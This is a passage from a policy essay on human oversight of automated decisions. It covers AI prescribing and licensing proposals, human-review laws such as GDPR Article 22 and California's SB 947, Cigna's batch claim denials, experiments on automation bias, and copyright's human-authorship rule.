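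For gradual disempowerment, the most important fact about this repeal is that humans still make all the decisions it affected. Doctors lost a formal power over nurses, but the nurses who gained from the change are also people who hold licences, can refuse an order and can vote.

### The supervising doctor and the five conditions

Supervising doctors were usually competent to disagree with the nurse because they had longer training, although a doctor from another specialty might know less about the case. But they often lacked the information to do so. Many did not read the notes, and those who did would usually see them after the patient had gone home, too late to change that day's treatment.

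How much time a doctor spent on supervision depended on the number of nurses and what the agreement paid for. With no limit on the number of nurses, a doctor could collect fees from many practices and spend very little time on each. The North Carolina Medical Board's *Supervision of midlevel practitioners* reminded doctors of their duty to provide adequate oversight, but it is hard for outsiders to measure whether oversight is adequate.

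A supervising doctor in North Carolina could stop a nurse from practising within a month by ending their agreement, a much greater power than the railway fireman ever had over an engineer. But the doctor had no power over individual prescriptions they never saw. Doctors also had only a weak incentive to object, because one who did so often might lose a paying client. Fear of a malpractice suit gave them a reason to object, but only if they expected something to go wrong.

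Overall, the rule preserved some doctors' income, but few of them still had a decision to make. Doctors who neither read the notes nor talked to the nurse supervised in name only.

### Therapy for people by people

In August 2025 Illinois enacted a law, effective immediately, that bars AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions. Licensed therapists may still use AI for paperwork and other support. Legislators have proposed similar protection for human care in other bills, including Rhode Island's S 2197 and Illinois's SB 3702, which lists nursing tasks that AI may not do.

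California nearly followed with SB 903. The bill responded to people using chatbots as therapists, sometimes with what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) calls "tragic outcomes". The Office of Senator Steve Padilla, its sponsor, said the bill would bar AI from interacting independently with clients, detecting their emotions or producing a treatment plan without a professional's review. Each violation could cost $10,000. Therapists could still use AI to support their work, according to Ibarra's *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (2026).

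The Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, as LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) shows. Both votes were well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the Senate had yet to consider an override. Newsom thought the restrictions too broad, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an article by the physician Azra Bihorac. For example, they required a professional to approve routine screening results directly. The bill allowed an AI system to score a mental-health questionnaire, but a professional had to interpret the score.

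On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding an AI recommendation. He objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to rule on clinical standards without the expertise to do so. The bill would also have limited companies' ability to defend against patients' lawsuits by arguing that the clinician should have overridden the AI.

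California did enact AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* explains that clinics and hospitals must take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed staff keep their independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. The law also bars AI from independently performing work that requires a licence. So California will require clinicians to use their own judgement without the extra protection AB 2575 would have given them for disagreeing. Of the five conditions for a meaningful role, incentive is most at risk, because a hospital that has paid for an AI system and built its schedule around it can make disagreement unpleasant without forbidding it.

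Bans on AI therapy can stop a company from selling a chatbot as a therapist, but lonely people can still describe the troubles they might take to a therapist to a general-purpose chatbot that isn't sold as one. Therapists may therefore lose clients despite their legal monopoly.

### Utah's automated prescriptions

Utah began its experiment with AI prescription renewals without changing its licensing laws. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant a company temporary relief from rules that block a new product, and in January 2026 it announced an agreement with the start-up Doctronic. The agreement runs for 12 months, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the state promised not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long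 as the company kept to a contract with safety and privacy terms.

The system may renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A licensed provider must already have prescribed the drug, and each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors review the system's output for the first 250 patients, after which it is meant to work without that review. The requirement for human review is therefore temporary by design, and a successful trial brings its end closer.

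Results for the first five months appeared in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So for every 100 requests, doctors would have refused or questioned six or seven renewals that the AI recommended. A disagreement doesn't prove that the AI was wrong, since doctors also disagree with one another. But the reviewers were not approving everything, and once they leave, nobody will catch such cases before the patient gets the drug.

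The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so the state has started an independent review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, and compared the information the AI has with what human prescribers usually have. That is a reasonable comparison for safety, but it takes ordinary practice as the standard. If busy doctors often renew drugs with little information, the AI may do so too.

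Utah's medical licensing board, which disciplines doctors, wrote to the AI office in April to raise concerns, and its members said the programme had blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). Another part of the state government had suspended the relevant rules for an AI system, apparently without involving the board.

The Healthy Technology Act, a federal bill introduced by Representative David Schweikert in January 2025, would let AI count as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration approved or cleared it.

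### A licence for the machine

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants states to make such arrangements permanent. Its model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would create a new kind of healthcare provider, a company licensed to treat patients through AI. With the highest grade of licence, the AI could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a person considering each case, though it could not prescribe controlled drugs. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.

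A company would proceed as follows.

1. It applies with proof of malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000 and the name of a licensed doctor as medical director.
2. The state has 30 days to say whether anything is missing, and then 90 days to decide. An ethics review can add 30 more.
3. If the state misses the deadline, the company gets a provisional licence automatically on swearing that it meets the minimum requirements. This automatic licence lasts up to 90 days while the state finishes its decision.
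4. An ordinary provisional licence lasts two years. The state can limit the number of patients or require doctors to confirm the first decisions, though many patients with serious conditions or poor access to doctors could get around limits on place and number.
5. The company gets a full licence if its AI meets or exceeds the performance of a "reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty. It can apply to finish early.

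The standard in the last step comes from malpractice law, where it sets the minimum care a patient can expect. As an entry test, it admits any machine that provides acceptable care, even if good doctors do better. It also gives no reason to keep a doctor once a machine has passed, because it measures results for patients, not human influence over medicine.

The Cicero Institute's bill also makes the licence hard to narrow. A new rule that materially restricts what the AI may do would need two-thirds of a nine-member board, or six votes. Four members would be licensed clinicians, one would represent the public, and four would be experts in fields such as AI, ethics or healthcare administration. The four experts could therefore block a restriction that every other member supported. The state would also have to produce substantial evidence of a danger to patients. In the earlier cases, who kept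 a job often depended on who bore the burden of proof, and the bill puts that burden on those who want to keep people involved.

The one person left is the medical director, who oversees the safety procedures and the rules for passing a case to a human. On paper, this gives the director more power over the system than most supervising doctors had. But the company appoints the director, and the post does not by itself make its holder liable for what the AI tells a patient. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), also by Bihorac, points out that a board can examine a licensed doctor and ask them to explain a choice. A company can pay a fine or lose its licence, but it has nobody who made the choice and could explain it.

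In October 2026, the AMA set out a framework under which AI should earn clinical authority "through evidence" and keep it through demonstrated performance. The AMA specifies in a footnote that licensing an AI system means authorising it for a defined clinical task, "not licensure to practice medicine". In a separate paper on liability, it proposed that developers should answer for what they build, health systems for how they use it, and doctors for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise.

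The AMA thus accepts that machines will take over some clinical functions. It disagrees with the Cicero Institute about who should hold the wider authority of a medical practitioner. A long series of narrow authorisations could still leave doctors with little to decide, even if only doctors could call their work medicine.

### Patients' safety or professional incomes

The Cicero Institute presents licensing as a way for doctors to protect their incomes, and promises oversight that serves public health instead. But its own bill protects the incomes of AI companies. It caps some damages for companies in the trial period, and stops insurers from refusing a covered service solely because an AI provided it. There was a similar mix of motives behind SB 903. Its co-sponsors included California's associations of psychologists and family therapists, whose members would have kept the work, but people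 in distress were also getting advice from chatbots with no clinician involved.

If concern for patients keeps a licensing rule in place, the rule should weaken as evidence accumulates that the AI is safe. It would stop covering low-risk tasks first, as in Utah, where the AI began with drugs that a clinician had already chosen. The rule might return after a scandal. But AI is improving quickly and a trial can produce results within months, so a rule based only on patient safety could lose its justification for many tasks within a few years.

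If the rule survives because it protects professional incomes, evidence should matter less. The rule would last as long as the profession had more political influence than its rivals, and would end when the profession lost in the legislature or struck a bargain. The history of nurse practitioners fits this explanation better. Many states kept compulsory supervision even though a large share of supervisors were not checking records, and some doctors had a direct interest in keeping it because they earned fees from it. The states that repealed it did so one at a time.

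Unlike nurse practitioners, AI companies have no votes, but they have money, and according to Bihorac, lobbyists are organising campaigns in several states for the 2027 legislative sessions. AI companies can also succeed without winning over a legislature. In California, the therapists' associations had the support of almost every legislator but lost to the governor. In Utah, a state government office suspended the rules by contract.

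Doctors may also find a compromise that protects their incomes better than a ban would. The law could let AI do the work but require a doctor to sign for it and collect a fee for each signature. Doctors' supervision of nurses shows that such an arrangement can last for decades, even if the doctors don't review the charts.

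## Human review of automated decisions

Laws in Europe and the United States let a machine recommend a decision about someone's job, credit or medical care, but require a person to make it. Legislators expect that person to catch the machine's mistakes and hear objections from the people affected. In practice, the person may barely review the recommendation. Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

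### Three ways to word the rule

A French law of 1978 barred officials and companies from judging a person's behaviour solely on the basis of an automated profile, and a European directive spread a similar rule in 1995. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, replaced the directive's rule in 2018 and gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guide, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, people can still put their side of the case, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

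Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If software refuses a loan and an employee clicks to confirm the refusal, the bank can argue that a person decided and that the article does not apply. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The UK version of the GDPR addresses the problem in Article 22A, under which a decision is solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement" (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*).

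The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. By March 2026, a compromise text from the EU's member governments appeared to have dropped that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee and override them. It does not require anyone to confirm each decision, except that two people must check biometric matches. A system could therefore satisfy Article 14 and still decide most cases without a person looking at them, as long as a suitable person could step in.

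Article 14 is also not yet in force. Its main obligations were due in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, that regulation entered into force on 27 July. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. The date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028.

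California's No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, also known as SB 947, covers only discipline and dismissal, but it tells the reviewer what to do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) gives the final text:

- An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone.
- An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision.
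- If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.
- The employer must tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system, that a human corroborated the output, and whom to contact about it.

No other American state bans relying solely on such a system for these decisions, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

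### How the duty to corroborate shrank

SB 947 originally required much more of the reviewer. In the spring of 2026, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, the reviewer had to carry out an independent investigation and compile supporting information whenever a system's output helped an employer decide. By the summer, according to a later analysis for the Legislature, the investigation was required only if the employer relied primarily on the output. The final law requires no independent investigation, and a reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that the system used to produce it.

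Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer because her scanner recorded 40 items an hour against a target of 60. A reviewer who had to investigate might talk to the packer's supervisor and learn that the scanner had been faulty for a week. Under the final law, the reviewer can confirm the decision after seeing the same 40 items an hour in the scanner log. That check would catch an error in the system's arithmetic but not in its data, and errors in the data are probably harder for the packer to prove.

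CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) sets out the bill's successive versions, which dropped other protections for workers. Workers can no longer sue for damages, so enforcement depends on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. They can ask for a description of the data the employer used about them, whereas earlier versions entitled them to a copy of the past 12 months' data. The bill also no longer covers "deactivation", the usual term for cutting a driver or courier off from an app. The penalty is $500 per violation, which a large employer might regard as a minor cost.

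The Act gives workers one considerable advantage in legal proceedings. Once somebody shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This may be difficult for an employer with no record of what its reviewer looked at. But the reviewer works for the employer, and while the Act protects employees who assert their rights under it, it doesn't expressly protect a reviewer who refuses to corroborate a dismissal that a manager wants.

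Newsom had vetoed a different version in 2025, so the sponsors may have had to choose between this law and none. *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, as saying that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans". But an employer can comply while the tool still supplies the recommendation, the evidence for it and the means of checking it.

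### Four types of American bill

Legislatures use a confusing range of terms for the human role, including "oversight", "meaningful review", "affirmative review" and "involvement". *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) sorts the American bills into four types. The table ranks them from weakest to strongest by how much independent work each requires from a person.

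| Type | What the person does | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple human review | Takes some part in the decision | Virginia's 2025 law on criminal-justice decisions | A glance may be enough |
| Worker in command | May reject, modify or override the output | The federal Right to Override Act, a bill covering healthcare workers | The worker has no time to use the power, or fears using it |
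| Extra weight for the worker's evaluation | Must gather evidence beyond the output | A 2026 Washington bill on school discipline | The worker looks only for evidence that agrees with the machine |
| Protected tasks | Does the task, which the machine may not do | A 2025 Texas law against using algorithms to deny health benefits | The employer uses the machine anyway and nobody notices |

A right to override ranks below a duty to gather evidence because a worker can hold the right without ever using it. A ban on the machine ranks highest because it leaves the person no recommendation to copy. Khan placed SB 947 in the third group in August 2026, when the bill still required reviewers to compile their own evidence. The version Newsom signed is closer to simple human review, although it gives reviewers a power to block the output that is stronger than anything in Virginia's law.

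Some of the weakest bills may encourage rubber-stamping. Khan describes proposals that excuse a business from disclosing its use of AI if any person has reviewed the result. A hospital that wants to avoid disclosure then has a reason to have someone glance at the result, and patients learn less than they would have without the reviewer.

Few bills deal with the reviewer's incentives. An early version of California's SB 1011, which covers critical infrastructure such as power and water, would have stopped companies from using performance targets that push workers to accept an AI model's recommendations. Legislators later removed that clause. Khan thinks union contracts may offer better templates, because the people who negotiate them know how the work is done.

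### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer denies it on medical grounds. In California, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may deny or reduce care as medically unnecessary. In 2024 the state added an explicit ban on leaving that decision to AI. Since 2026, Arizona has required the insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement. Washington passed a physician-review law this year, according to Khan.

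Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") is more than a decade old and much simpler than modern AI. ProPublica based its account on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

1. Cigna's staff drew up a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which the company would pay for each.
2. Software compared every relevant claim with the list and flagged the mismatches.
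3. A company doctor signed off on the flagged claims in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50.
4. The patient received a letter, signed by a doctor, saying that the treatment was not medically necessary.

Doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 denials, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at that speed, or one working week. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of nearly 80 doctors over the same two months.

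The requirement for a doctor had previously protected patients whatever the doctor's judgement, because reviewing a claim was expensive. A denial could cost Cigna a few hundred dollars to process, since a nurse and then a medical director had to look at it, so it made more sense to pay for cheap tests. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list of tests it denied without individual review, and estimated that it would then deny 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 a claim, so Cigna would probably have lost money on these denials if it had reviewed each one individually.

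Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and that it was incorrect to describe the system as a way to reject claims unexamined. It also said that PxDx never stops patients from getting care, since the review happens after treatment. That last point is true, but a denial may leave the patient with the bill. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

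Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though van Terheyden could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Reading the file is necessary for a good review but does not guarantee one, since the second doctor apparently consulted the records and still decided poorly.

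Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The company argued that PxDx satisfied California's law because its doctors could approve or deny each claim. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that, if the patients' allegations were true, the algorithm was making the denials, and doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee it. The court had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. But it shows that a signature may not satisfy a law that reserves a decision for a doctor.

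Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty could proceed, but only for some of the patients. Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six, including the woman the case is named after, and they had no evidence to rebut it. Patients cannot easily tell whether a machine or a doctor denied their claims. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

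By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Both sides proposed to keep arguing until March 2027 about whether the case can cover other patients, and an earlier order set the trial for November 2027. A court may therefore need more than four years to find out whether doctors were making the decisions.

### Polish job centres and Uber's risk team

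From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups according to their answers to a questionnaire, and the group determined what help they could get. People in the third group, whom the software rated furthest from finding work, were eligible for very little. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they did so in 0.58% of cases.

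The clerks reportedly left results alone because they lacked time, worried about how their supervisors would react, or assumed that a computer must be objective. These reasons have little to do with accuracy, and a short questionnaire cannot capture much of a person's situation, so accurate software is an unlikely explanation. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because the government had set out its rules in a regulation instead of a statute, not because the clerks' role was nominal. The government abolished the scheme the following year.

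Uber cut several drivers off from its app after its software detected signs of fraud, and the drivers went to court. Uber said that the decisions were not solely automated because members of a specialist risk team had examined each case. A Dutch court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown the staff's involvement to be much more than symbolic. The drivers were therefore entitled to information about how the system had reached its decisions.

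The appeal court thus put the burden of proof on the company, as SB 947 does. This matters because only the company knows how long its staff spent on a case, what they saw and how often they disagreed. A driver who had to prove that the review had no substance would need Uber's records.

### What experiments on oversight have found

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, tested how errors in ChatGPT's advice affected the diagnoses of 44 doctors. All of them had taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult the advice. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors who saw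 unaltered advice. The sample is small and the cases were on paper, but the doctors had more training in AI than most reviewers will get, and nobody required them to follow the advice.

People do better when they have information that the machine lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied real decisions by staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used software that scored the risk in reports of child neglect. A technical fault gave some families the wrong score, and the staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had details of the allegation from the call and could look up the family's records, whereas the Pakistani doctors had only the case description that the chatbot had also seen. A law that lets reviewers check a decision against the machine's own data, as SB 947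 does, can leave them without the extra information that has made people most useful.

Reviewers also make mistakes by rejecting good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. Access barely improved the median score, which was 76% with the model and 74% without it, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who did not use it. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the gap has probably grown.

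*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, combining the results of 106 experiments. On average, a person and a machine together did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, the kind of task that review laws cover. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the machine at the task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the machine was better.

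These experiments covered systems from before mid-2023, and few participants faced the consequences a doctor or caseworker would. But the pattern weakens any defense of human review based only on improving accuracy, especially as machines overtake people at more tasks.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A regulator could use the researchers' method to find out whether a reviewer is doing anything. Suppose an insurer's software proposes 2,400 denials a day, and each reviewer has six hours to read files. At 12 minutes a file, a reviewer gets through 30 a day, so the insurer needs 80 reviewers. At 90 seconds a file, a reviewer gets through 240, so the insurer needs only ten and saves 70 salaries. A law that requires only "review by a physician" allows either arrangement.

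The insurer reports that its ten reviewers overturn 0.4% of the proposed denials, or about ten a day. This override rate is the software's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers catch, and the regulator knows neither number. The software might be wrong in 0.5% of cases, with reviewers catching four errors out of five, or it might be wrong in 2% of cases, with reviewers catching one error out of five and letting 38 wrong denials through every day.

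The regulator can measure the second number directly by planting errors. It asks independent doctors to prepare 100 files in which the proposed denial is clearly wrong, and adds them to the queue over a month. The reviewers will read about 50,000 real files in that time, so the extra work is negligible. If they catch about 80 of the planted files, their true catch rate is probably between 72% and 88%. If they catch about 20, it is probably between 12% and 28%. This is enough to tell the two teams apart, but not to judge each reviewer, who would see only ten of the planted files.

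The regulator could then require a catch rate of, say, 70%, and leave the insurer to decide how many reviewers and minutes it needs. It would have to avoid some obvious traps:

- The planted errors should resemble the software's real ones. Anyone can spot a hysterectomy billed for a man, whereas van Terheyden's blood test would be a fair question.
- Reviewers could pass by overturning everything, so the regulator must also count how often they reverse correct denials.
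- The insurer must not know which files are planted, but somebody has to withdraw them before they affect a patient or the accounts.

Airport security already tests its operators this way. Screening software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags and records whether the operator notices. This also keeps operators alert, because they see threats more often than they otherwise would. None of the laws described above requires such a test. Without one, a regulator mostly has to rely on timing data and override rates, which can show that a review was impossibly fast but seldom that a slower one was done well.

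### The case against requiring a person

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) argues that requiring humans to make decisions can harm the people affected. Lobel says legislators should compare AI with the tired, inconsistent and sometimes prejudiced people who do the work now, but compare it with perfection instead. If a machine finds cancers more accurately than a doctor, a rule that gives the doctor the final word will cause some tumours to be missed. Lobel wants the law to recognise a right to automation and, in some cases, to prohibit human intervention.

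Lobel's argument is most convincing where the human step is the obstacle. Many Americans with a criminal record are legally entitled to have it cleared but must apply, and many never do. Software could find and clear the eligible records without an application. Lobel also thinks rules requiring a human decider lead people to fear AI more than the evidence justifies, and she cites experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide.

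Some of her evidence supports a weaker conclusion. The child-welfare study she cites, by Amit Haim, found benefits from tools that assist caseworkers, which supports giving people better software rather than removing them. She also treats accuracy as the main thing a decision-maker owes the person affected. But someone who loses a job or a benefit may also want reasons, a chance to say what the record leaves out, and an identifiable person who has to answer for the result. Article 22 protects these interests by giving people the right to express their view and contest the decision. Even if a system is right 99% of the time, the people in the other 1% are owed an explanation, and they cannot know in advance which group they are in.

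This reply justifies human review of appeals more clearly than human review of first decisions. But few people appeal. If patients had appealed 5% of Cigna's 300,000 denials, no person would have read the other 285,000 cases.

Physician-review laws suggest a compromise. Under most of them, a machine may approve a claim at once, but only a doctor may deny it. Patients then get quick approvals, which meets part of Lobel's objection, and the insurer has to pay for a doctor's time whenever it wants to refuse. Doctors would still wrongly deny some claims that a better machine would have approved. But the rule prevents machines from refusing anyone, and refusals are the decisions people most need to be able to contest.

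### Who decided, and why the rule survives

Cigna's doctors were qualified to disagree with the software and had formal authority to do so. But they lacked the time, and because they did not open the files, they also lacked the information. They also had an incentive not to disagree, because a monthly scorecard showed how many PxDx cases each of them had handled. The rule kept a small amount of paid work for doctors but left them almost no decisions to make.

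People at Cigna were still making decisions, though at an earlier stage. A former paediatrician, Alan Muney, led the team that built the list, and officials who discussed the nerve test in 2014 knew roughly how many patients their choice would affect. They settled more cases in one meeting than a careful reviewer could in years. The law regulated the signature on each denial but not the list, through which people had real power over the system. If an insurer replaces such a list with a model that learns its own criteria from past claims, fewer people will hold that power, and a law about signatures will not cover the change.

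The rule has lasted well. The French version is nearly fifty years old, California has just extended it to dismissals, and among the examples here only Britain has relaxed it much. One reason is probably that superficial compliance costs companies little. Railways spent decades trying to get rid of firemen because each one drew a full wage, but an insurer that can satisfy the law with 100 hours of clicking has no need to lobby for repeal. Testing reviewers with planted errors or requiring a minimum time per case would make their role more meaningful, but it would also give companies a much stronger reason to fight the rule.

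## Human authorship and inventorship

Anyone in the United States may publish a novel that a machine wrote, but nobody can own the copyright, the exclusive right to copy and sell it, because copyright covers only what a person created. A patent also requires a human inventor. A company that replaces all its writers or scientists with AI may therefore be unable to stop competitors from copying what it sells. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to reconsider the rule for copyright. People still release machine-made work, and by October the music service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day.

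### What a company loses without a human author

Suppose a publisher can pay an illustrator and a writer $20,000 for a children's book, or generate one with AI for almost nothing. Before paying for the content, the publisher expects to earn $60,000 if it has exclusive rights to the book, but only $10,000 if rivals can reprint it. If only the human-made book gets exclusive rights, the publisher makes $40,000 by hiring people and about $10,000 by using AI, so it hires people.

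The human authorship requirement gives businesses no reason to hire people for work that nobody would bother to copy. A hotel that needs background music or a picture for this week's menu earns the same with or without copyright, so it has no legal reason to pay a musician or an illustrator. The requirement may even help machine-made work spread, because anyone can reuse such work freely.

The publisher's third choice is to generate the book with AI, pay somebody $500 to revise it, and claim copyright in the result. How well the rule keeps people involved depends on what protection the law gives the publisher for that revision.

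### Thaler's machine

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested the rule by claiming to have contributed nothing. In 2019 he applied to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain* says Thaler described it as "Created autonomously by machine", named his "Creativity Machine" as the only author and listed himself as the owner.

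The Copyright Office refused, and in 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal. The court pointed out that many provisions of the Copyright Act make sense only if authors are human. For example, copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to the author's widow or children. The Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up the question in a later case.

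Few companies will follow Thaler in telling the Office that no person made their product. The main question for most companies is how much a person has to do to count as its author or inventor.

### How much a person must contribute

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that copyright requires a person to have determined enough of the work's expression, meaning the particular words, shapes or sounds rather than the idea behind them. Writing prompts is not enough. According to the Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), people can meet the standard by including their own work in the input so that it remains visible in the output, or by creatively arranging or changing the output.

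The report illustrated the point with an AI-generated picture of a cat in a robe. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists details the prompt did not specify, including the cat's breed, colouring and pose, the clothes under its robe and a stray human hand.

The artist Jason Allen is challenging the Office's view of prompts in a federal court in Colorado. He made "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" with the image generator Midjourney, and the picture won a state art competition in 2022. He says he entered prompts at least 624 times and that the picture reflects his own conception. The U.S. Copyright Office's brief, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), compares him to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one, while the painter remains the author. The brief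 also describes 12 pictures that Midjourney made from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". All showed a green ceramic owl, but the shapes, shades and eyes differed, and the person who typed the prompt had chosen none of those details.

Allen compares his picture to a photograph. In 1884 the Supreme Court allowed copyright in a portrait photograph because the photographer had posed the sitter and arranged the costume and light. Photographers have also always depended on luck, and in 1951 an appeals court suggested that a copyist startled by a clap of thunder could claim copyright in the resulting mistake. The Copyright Office replies that the copyist made the mistake himself, whereas Midjourney made Allen's picture.

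The Office's position makes more sense as a test of control than of effort, which American copyright law does not reward. Under that test, a tourist's one-second snapshot may qualify because the tourist decides where to stand and what to leave out of the frame. Allen's hundreds of attempts do not qualify, because a Midjourney user in 2022 found out what was in the picture only when it appeared.

This reasoning may not hold as tools improve. The government says in a footnote that the case does not concern models released since early 2025, which let users edit an image with plain instructions. Someone who tells such a model to move a lamp to the left and turn a woman's face towards it may control the picture about as closely as a photographer does. But another AI system could write those instructions, and the picture would look the same. The case was still pending in late May 2026, according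 to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

### From prompt to registration

Allen's application shows what the Office asks for and how it checks.

1. Allen typed prompts, picked from the four images that Midjourney offered each time, and asked for variations until he had one he liked. In the Office's view, copyright covers none of this image.
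2. He corrected flaws in Photoshop and used other software to enlarge the picture. Copyright can cover the Photoshop changes if they are creative enough.
3. In September 2022 he applied to register the whole picture, named himself as the only author and did not mention AI. An applicant must exclude any more than trivial part that a machine generated. A brief description is enough, and the Office does not require a list of tools or the proportion each one created.
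4. The Office found out about Midjourney because the picture had been in the national news. An examiner asked for the prompts. Allen refused to hand them over, comparing this to explaining a magic trick, and gave a general description instead.
5. The examiner accepted that he had added "new creative authorship" and offered to consider registering that part if he disclaimed the rest. Allen declined, lost two requests for reconsideration, and sued.

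The government says Allen could probably have registered the picture if he had agreed to the disclaimer. He would then have owned his changes, and anyone could have copied the image underneath. But if an artist keeps the original output private, rivals see only the finished picture and cannot easily tell which parts they may copy. Copyright in a few details may therefore discourage them from copying any of it.

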